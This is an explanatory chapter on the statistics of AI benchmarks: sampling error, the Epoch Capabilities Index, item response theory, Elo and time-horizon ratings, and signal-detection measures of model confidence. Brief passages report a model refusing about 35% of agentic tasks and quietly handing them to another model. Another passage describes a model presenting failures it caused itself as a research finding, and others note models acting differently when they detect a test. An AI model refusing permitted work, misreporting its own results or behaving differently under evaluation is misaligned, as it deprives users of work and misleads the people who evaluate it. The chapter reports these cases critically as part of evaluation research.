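Even with every condition fixed, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a proportion *p* of right answers to *n* questions,

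*standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

At 97% on 544 questions, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 544) = 0.0073, or about 0.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 95.5% to 98.5%.

The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is larger, at 0.7 × √2, or about 1 point. A two-point gap is two standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in 20. Such a gap is weak evidence on its own that one model is better, and weaker still if someone picked it out from many pairs of models. The single-try scores of the top five models on Humanity's First Exam span 2.2 points. Their published intervals, ±1.5 to ±1.7 points, are slightly wider than the formula gives because the calculation allows for the four questions in a family being related.

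Asking the same 544 questions six times averages out the model's own randomness, but it narrows the interval less than asking 3,264 different questions would. Astra nearly always gets a question right every time or never, so the extra runs barely narrow its interval. They help more with a model like Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got 84% of questions right at least once in four tries but only 53% right all four times.

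Comparing the models question by question is often much more precise. Suppose model A gets 528 of the 544 questions right and model B gets 517, a gap of two points. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap, so only the disagreements matter:

*standard error of the gap = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n*

where *a* counts the questions that only A got right and *b* those that only B got right. If B missed all 16 of A's failures and 11 more, then *a* is 11 and *b* is 0. The standard error is 0.6 points, and the gap is more than three times as large. If the two models never missed the same question, *a* is 27 and *b* is 16. The standard error doubles to 1.2 points, and the same gap could easily be luck.

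Real models tend to miss the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few errors. Test-givers who publish only total scores leave this information out.

The calculation matters more for small tests. Fable's 8.7-point lead over Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 comes from 55 games. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of that gap could be as high as 8 points, so we would need to compare the models game by game to be confident in the lead. On the 90 metacognition questions in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, a score of 70% would have a standard error of nearly 5 points.

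### A score that Epoch AI could not reproduce

As Jo and Wilson's formula implies, adding questions or runs will not correct a difference in settings. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI, a research group, gave the model the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The group suspects that the settings differed but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is.

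Some of Epoch AI's other results show that a formatting rule can lower a score substantially. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The software gave no points unless the reply contained "Answer" followed by a letter in the required format, and the model often didn't use that format.

The usual remedy is to publish everything others need to repeat the test. Epoch AI releases the code that defines most of its tasks and, for most of them, logs of the models' replies. It uses Inspect, a shared software framework, with an empty system prompt and each model's default temperature. This lets others trace a discrepancy, but shared software can still suit some models better than others, as with ARC Prize's harness. Epoch AI reached OpenAI's models through an interface that OpenAI now advises developers to stop using. That probably matters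 less for single questions, where there is no earlier reasoning to lose.

Evaluators also have to establish which model did the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Only a separate log showed the switch, so the evaluators had to report scores with and without those tasks.

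### Keeping the questions secret

Publishing the questions themselves creates a different problem, called contamination. If the questions, or close copies, enter a model's training data, the score may reflect memory. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on earlier ARC puzzles, which encode colours as numbers. The model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This strongly suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though it does not prove that the model had memorised any answers.

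For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and withheld 110, which it deliberately made different from the public ones. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score proves. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest.

Keeping questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, and testers still have to send them to the company whose model they are testing. ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms required the company to retain the data. Private questions can also still look like test questions. Models now often identify a prompt as a likely test, so a score may reflect how a model behaves when tested rather than in ordinary use.

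## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark can compare only the models that took it, and only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Two models that both score 99%, or both score 0%, may differ a lot in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale on which recent models tend to underestimate themselves, is an attempt to overcome both limits. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, even if the models took different tests.

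### From scores to a common scale

The index relies on item response theory, which testing specialists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A student with 60% on a hard exam may be better than one with 80% on an easy exam. To find out, a statistician estimates the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together, from all the results at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does the same for models and benchmarks, with this formula:

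*expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, which is its index value. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model with *C* = *D* has an expected score of 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The logistic function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 has an *α*(*C* − *D*) of 0.5 and an expected score of 62%. For a model at 130, the values are −1.5 and 18%. Near the middle of the curve, each index point adds about 2.5 percentage points to the expected score. Far above the middle, it adds almost nothing. Between 190 and 200, the expected score rises only from 98.9% to 99.6%, so this benchmark would be nearly useless for comparing two models in that range.

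Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that led to ARC-AGI-3.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

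ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, but models also outgrow it sooner.

In its usual form, item response theory deals with single questions rather than whole benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with two extra parameters:

*chance of a right answer = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty and *a* is the slope. The floor *c* allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. On a four-option question with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly.

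If stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match a question's answer key, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, drawing on several strong models' opinions, judged the key to be wrong for 95% of the 200 questions they flagged most strongly. Epoch AI's method cannot find such errors because it uses only total benchmark scores, not answers to individual questions.

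### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Suppose model A scores 62% on benchmark X, model B scores 62% on benchmark Y, and neither was tested on the other benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, each model is 5 points above the difficulty of its own benchmark. These scores don't show which model is stronger, because Y could be much harder or much easier than X.

We can compare models A and B using a third model that took both tests. Suppose the third model scores 50% on X and 27% on Y. Its capability then equals the difficulty of X and is 10 points below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 10 points harder than X. Model B is therefore 10 points ahead of model A, although the two never took the same test.

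Without the third model, we could raise Y's difficulty and model B's capability by any equal amount without changing any expected score. And if the only shared model happened to be unusually good at Y, we would underestimate both Y's difficulty and model B's capability.

More overlap makes such accidents less important. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. It excluded any model with three or fewer results. The current rule is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which a score is most informative.

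According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group, Anthropic built an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect those private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

Even with plenty of overlap, the data don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch AI now fixes the scale with two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at medium reasoning effort) at 150, much as Celsius used the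 freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What the error bars cover

Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values that best fit the scores. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of plausible sets, each containing a capability for every language model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A language model's published index value is its average across the sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each of the two anchor models keeps a fixed value across the sets, so it has no interval. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to the anchors.

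The width of an interval depends on how far scores scatter around the curve and how many scores a model has. Suppose scores typically miss the expected value by 10 percentage points near the middle of the curve. With a slope of 0.1, an estimate from one benchmark is then typically off by about 4 index points. If the errors are independent, four such benchmarks reduce this to 2 points and sixteen reduce it to 1. The 90% interval would then be about ±3.3 points with four benchmarks and ±1.6 with sixteen, not counting uncertainty about the benchmarks themselves.

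The leading models are only a few points apart. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's score can change when other models' results are added, even if its own results stay the same. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places.

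Overlapping intervals do not show whether one model is ahead of another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison as one reason for the change of method. Each plausible set contains all the models, so we can count the sets in which one model beats another. If model A is ahead in 3,600 of 4,000 sets, the probability that it is more capable is 90%, even if the two models' intervals overlap.

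That probability assumes that the statistical model is right. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) drew attention to how the model handles perfect scores. The probability distribution that Epoch AI uses for the scatter of scores cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so the group lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one with an expected score of 99% is 46 points above it. The fit allows for noise and doesn't convert a score directly into a capability, but the example shows why the value used for perfect scores can affect the strongest models' estimates.

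### Ratings from votes and from human working time

Another common method is to show people two models' answers and ask which is better. In the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor has a strength *s*, and

*chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))*

If A's strength doubles, its odds of winning against any given opponent also double. Elo ratings, used in chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, usually set so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The index uses similar mathematics, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

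EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives an example from AA-3D, a leaderboard whose 55 tasks involve building interactive 3D scenes. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 led with 1,271 (95% interval 1,246 to 1,297), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,204 (1,176 to 1,232) and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, a 67-point lead means Fable's scene should beat Sonnet's about 60% of the time.

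Unlike the index, Bradley-Terry strengths have a true zero, so one can meaningfully be twice another, but the ratio describes only the odds of winning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that the best chess engines never lose to people, yet few would call them infinitely better at chess. Voters may also reward something other than correctness. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would. Relative to their own averages, the models did better on preference benchmarks than on factual questions.

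METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures models' abilities in human working time. It gives models mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with 50% success. A horizon of two hours is much easier to interpret than an index value of 150, though it is based on a narrower set of tasks.

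The index and the time horizon rank models in largely the same order. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with known horizons, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

Under that relation, a 20-point gain multiplies the horizon by 16. A model that manages 10-minute tasks would then manage tasks of 2 hours 40 minutes, and another 20 points would take it to about 43 hours. The same models therefore seem to improve steadily on a chart of the index and explosively on a chart of the horizon. *No good y-axis* notes the odd result that, if the horizon is treated as ability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

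### Whether the steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not increase linearly with the index.

The main objection is that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. With a logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 50% to 73%. A different S-curve could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the practical effect of this choice alone is modest. The index correlates at about .97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks would look much like a chart of index values.

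A more serious concern in the essay is that people write benchmarks to suit current models. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty than the last, models would still climb from 20% to 80% on each new test about as quickly as before, and progress would look steady. The narrowing would show up in the statistical model as a steeper slope, but only because the model assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. It is not obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all do so. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

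An apparent acceleration in AI progress could therefore come partly from a change in the benchmarks. Time horizons might not be an independent check because, according to the essay, the same artefact could affect both measures. One partial test would be to refit the index for each model with only the benchmarks that existed before its release.

This objection matters for claims about the size or speed of a gain, but it does little to weaken the claim that a model scoring 166 is more capable than one scoring 150.

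### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but they used one to see how well the simplest version would work. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified.

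At the top of the scale, the separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering also differ from the overall index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but Lee reports 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher in software engineering, at 167. A programmer who used the overall index to choose between them would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

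Adding people to the scale makes the problem worse. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single number can't rank people above these models on puzzles and below them on science. A four-axis extension of the index gives each test-taker separate values for fluid intelligence (mainly puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does.

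A single index hides real differences, but estimating four axes reliably requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits gave different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of ten runs placed some human groups and older models differently.

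Specialisation can also bias the estimates of difficulty. Suppose the first models to take a new programming test all come from a company that concentrates on programming. They will do better than their overall capability predicts, so the test will look easier than it is, and a general-purpose model that takes it later will seem weaker than it is. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks was probably too high, because few models had done well on them yet. ADeLe, a method that rates what each question demands, is meant to produce scales that do not depend on which other models took the test.

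Companies can also train for particular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' scores on the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones. Outside the index, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model, agreed with 78% of the answer keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that was better at judging answers should have agreed with fewer of them. Its training data may have included the test material, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

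### Epoch AI's own work as a test

No point on the index marks the level of a competent employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares leading models with one by giving them some of Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI tested six models in October on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results against the standards for human staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

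Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. The researchers would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. The models did best on clearly defined jobs, such as programming and data analysis. Epoch AI had already removed one basic task, making a simple chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

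Hong ran the test again in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. The index ranks models against one another, so their scores would be just as high if every model were far below a competent employee. Hong's result is a reason not to treat first place as proof that a model is ready to work alone.

One failure from October involved the kind of monitoring that Nelson and Narens described. In a task that required a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Yet a total score counts this lapse as missed requirements, just as it does a cluttered chart.

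### What the index leaves out about meta-level ability

The benchmarks behind the index, which include the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the mathematics problems of FrontierMath and the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, have the same limitation. A model gets credit for a right answer or a working program, whether it was sure or guessing. Monitoring may help it do so, for example when it notices and corrects a slip in a calculation, but a model that never made the slip would get the same score. Two models that score 160 on the index could therefore differ widely in how well they recognise their own mistakes.

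The index is more useful as a control. If a metacognition score rises and falls with the index across models, it may only be another measure of general capability, much as Kearns found that supposedly distinct capabilities were often proxies for model size. Researchers could check this by building a metacognition index like the mathematics index, if enough models took the same metacognition tests. A mathematics index of 170 means that a model does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with an overall index of 170. If the metacognition index matched the overall index for every model, within the error bars, it would add no information. A model with 160 overall and 170 for metacognition would be better at judging its own work than one would expect from its task scores, provided that the metacognition tests measured that ability.

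## Confidence ratings scored with signal detection theory

To find out how well a model judges its own work, a tester can ask it a question and then ask how confident it is in its answer. Psychologists call answering the question the Type 1 task and rating confidence the Type 2 task.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. Both get 60 right, and both say they are "sure" 60 times.

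| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 54 | 36 |
| Sure and wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Unsure and right | 6 | 24 |
| Unsure and wrong | 34 | 16 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Models A and B are both calibrated on average, because each is sure of 60% of its answers and gets 60% right. But A is right 90% of the time when it is sure and 15% of the time when it is unsure, while B is right 60% of the time either way. A user can therefore use A's ratings, but not B's, to decide which answers to trust. Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so A has high metacognitive sensitivity and B has none.

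The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the Type 2 ROC curve. To draw the curve, a researcher picks a confidence level, treats every rating at or above it as high, and plots the share of right answers with high ratings against the share of wrong answers with high ratings. Each confidence level gives one point. With only two levels, the area is

*area = (1 + share of right answers rated sure − share of wrong answers rated sure) / 2*

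For A, the area is (1 + 54/60 − 6/40) / 2 = 0.875. For B, it is (1 + 36/60 − 24/40) / 2 = 0.5. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so B's ratings are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A model can also be sensitive but badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. The area is a perfect 1 despite the extreme overconfidence. Relabelling easily fixes this fault, because anyone who knows the habit can read 99% as "wrong", but it could not fix B's ratings.

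Much of the research on confidence in language models builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They had Anthropic models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. Answers to which the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a probability above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models that Anthropic had further trained to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment that spread their probabilities more evenly largely fixed this on three tests.

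### Correcting for ordinary accuracy

*The future of metacognition research* notes that the area does not depend on how freely someone says "sure", but does depend on how well they do the Type 1 task, which is a weakness in a measure of metacognition. Signal detection theory explains why the area depends on task performance and offers a correction.

The theory deals with tasks that have two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence for "positive". Across many positive sentences, the evidence forms a bell curve around a high value, and across negative sentences it forms one around a lower value. The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* (pronounced "d prime"):

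*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has *z* values of about 1 and −1, so its *d′*, the difference between them, is about 2.

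The same evidence limits how good the confidence ratings can be. An ideal rater is confident when the evidence lies far from the threshold and unsure when it lies close. If the two curves are far apart, nearly all the errors come from evidence close to the threshold and are easy to flag. If the curves overlap heavily, some errors come from evidence far from the threshold, and even an ideal rater will be confident in them. An ideal rater with no preference for either answer gets an area of about 0.66 when *d′* is 1 and about 0.90 when *d′* is 3. An easier task can therefore raise a model's area a lot without improving how it monitors itself.

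*Meta-d′* is the *d′* that an ideal rater would need to produce the confidence ratings the model actually gave. Researchers estimate it by searching for the value whose predicted ratings best fit the real ones. They then divide:

*metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′*

If a model's *d′* is 2 but its ratings look like those of an ideal rater with a *d′* of 1.5, the ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and 0 means that they reflect none. Because an easier task raises both numbers, the ratio should remove most of the effect of task difficulty.

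This works only if the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, the ratings rest on the same evidence as the answers, and stronger evidence leads to higher ratings. Model A's open questions do not fit these assumptions. If each question had two possible answers, an ideal rater who got 60% of them right would have an area of about 0.58, far below A's 0.875. A could exceed 0.58 only by gaining information after it had answered. On open questions, A's score is unremarkable, because a model can easily give a low confidence rating when it lacks the relevant information, such as who won a certain election.

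The ratio is imperfect even for people doing two-choice tasks. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that it still depends somewhat on accuracy and varies a lot between occasions. In Rahnev's data, the ratio's agreement across days was only .42 with 400 trials and .16 with 50. The underlying measure, meta-*d′*, does fall when confidence tracks accuracy less closely. When Rahnev corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings in one dataset, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones, the average meta-*d′* fell from 1.14 to 0.98.

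### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean gave language models tasks with two possible answers to stay close to the theory. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. In the same reply, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with each sentence in a separate conversation.

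| Task | Model | *d′* | Meta-*d′* / *d′* | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
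| | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every model's ratings carried real information about its errors, but none used all of the evidence that its answers implied.

GPT-5's area fell from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, but its *d′* also fell and its ratio hardly changed. The area alone would have suggested a large loss of self-monitoring. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the area closely followed *d′* (rank correlation .9). The area and the ratio can also rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a larger area than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

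Ratings can be of little use even when the ratio is respectable. On the missing-word task, Mistral's ratio was 0.69, but its area was only 0.55, so using its ratings to find its mistakes would have worked little better than chance. The task was hard for Mistral, so there was little evidence to base the ratings on. Mistral also gave nearly all its ratings at two of the five levels on at least one task, and such coarse ratings lower the area. The area is more relevant for choosing which answers to check, while the ratio is better for comparing how well models monitor themselves.

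Even then, the comparison depends on the set-up. GPT-5 reasoned at a medium setting before it answered, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, so DeepSeek's lower ratios are weak evidence of how it would do with reasoning. Servajean and Servajean also note that the results could change with the number of confidence levels, the temperature, and whether one prompt or two are used.

The large number of trials matters because the measure needs enough errors to work with. At a *d′* of 3.24, a model that favours neither answer gets only about 5% of sentences wrong, or roughly 1,000 out of 20,000. Getting enough errors is harder with stronger models. A model that gets 98% of 500 questions right makes only 10 errors, far too few to estimate how well its confidence ratings distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A useful test for such a model needs questions it often gets wrong.

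### Open questions and a grading error

Most questions people ask chatbots have more than two possible answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* has no proper meaning for such questions, because the model is not choosing between two kinds of stimulus. A researcher can apply the theory anyway by treating "right answer" and "wrong answer" as the two kinds. But then *d′* and meta-*d′* both come from the same table of confidence ratings, and their ratio stays near 1 however good the model's monitoring is.

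Cacioli had made this mistake in an earlier version of the same paper. Its ratios turned out to reflect mainly whether a model's confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. The current version uses a measure from information theory instead, adapted from Dayan's *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023):

*information score = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)*

*H* is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces it. For model A, which is right 60% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits without a rating and 0.53 bits on average with one. So A's ratings remove 46% of the uncertainty, while B's remove none. The formula doesn't assume normal distributions and works for any kind of question.

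Cacioli applied signal detection theory to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the measure of confidence. The models gave no ratings, so the study measures a signal in their output rather than anything they report about themselves.

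On the 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, confidence removed between 15% (for Gemma-2-9B) and 30% (for the base version of Llama-3-8B) of the uncertainty. On Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, the range was 8.5% to 15.7%, with Mistral-7B lowest. Among the trivia topics, all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, which a single average can hide. Raising the temperature made every model less accurate but barely changed the information score of three of them.

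The earlier version had also reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception. That finding came largely from a grading error. The automatic grader often rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's answers that people judged correct, and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the grader, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its information score dropped from first to third place. The rank correlation between accuracy and information score weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions.

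Grading errors can distort any Type 2 measure. If a grader marks a confident right answer as wrong, the model appears to be confidently mistaken. The corrected grader still isn't reliable, because about 18% of the answers it rejects are right, and the rate differs between models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* cites agreement with Cacioli's signal detection results as evidence of its validity, but it used the results from before the grader was corrected.

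The practical result is better supported. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raises accuracy from 48% to 74% for the base Llama model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. The four models rank in the same order by accuracy gain as by information score. This is what we would expect if the score measured something useful, although four models is a small sample.

### Changing the confidence scale

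Testers usually ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions and maths problems, and found that each gave one of just three numbers in at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did.

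Dai and Wang then gave the models other scales. This table shows how meta-*d′*/*d′*, as they calculated it, changed:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
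| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Every model got its best result on the 0–20 scale. The models ranked in the same order on the first three scales, which is encouraging for comparisons that use one scale throughout. Comparing results across studies is riskier because the scales may differ. Maverick on the 0–20 scale would appear to monitor itself better than GPT-5.2 on the 0–5 scale, although it does worse whenever both models use the same scale.

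Models favored round numbers even on irregular scales. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's ratings were multiples of five, and 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell clearly outside the range. Ending the scale at 97 instead of 100 slightly lowered every model's ratio.

Cacioli's objection applies to these ratios. Dai and Wang calculated *d′* from how well the confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-*d′* is supposed to measure. Their ratio therefore does not correct for accuracy in the intended way, and the differences between models are hard to interpret. Comparisons between scales are safer, because each model's accuracy stayed about the same across scales.

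But part of the scale effect may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and counted those above a cut-off as high confidence. With a cut-off of 0.9, for example, a rating of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale, where it becomes 0.95, but not on the 60–100 scale, where it becomes 0.875. A model that habitually gave 95 would therefore get a different score on each scale, even if its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones stayed the same.

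The wording of the request also affects the ratings. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the same fixed answers again with equivalent prompts in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. The ratings changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes are small, but they would have reversed the decision on 4% to 9% of the answers for a user who accepted only those rated 0.8 or higher.

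### Training models to predict their accuracy

A model that gives poor confidence ratings may have the relevant information but never have learned to report it. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the target.

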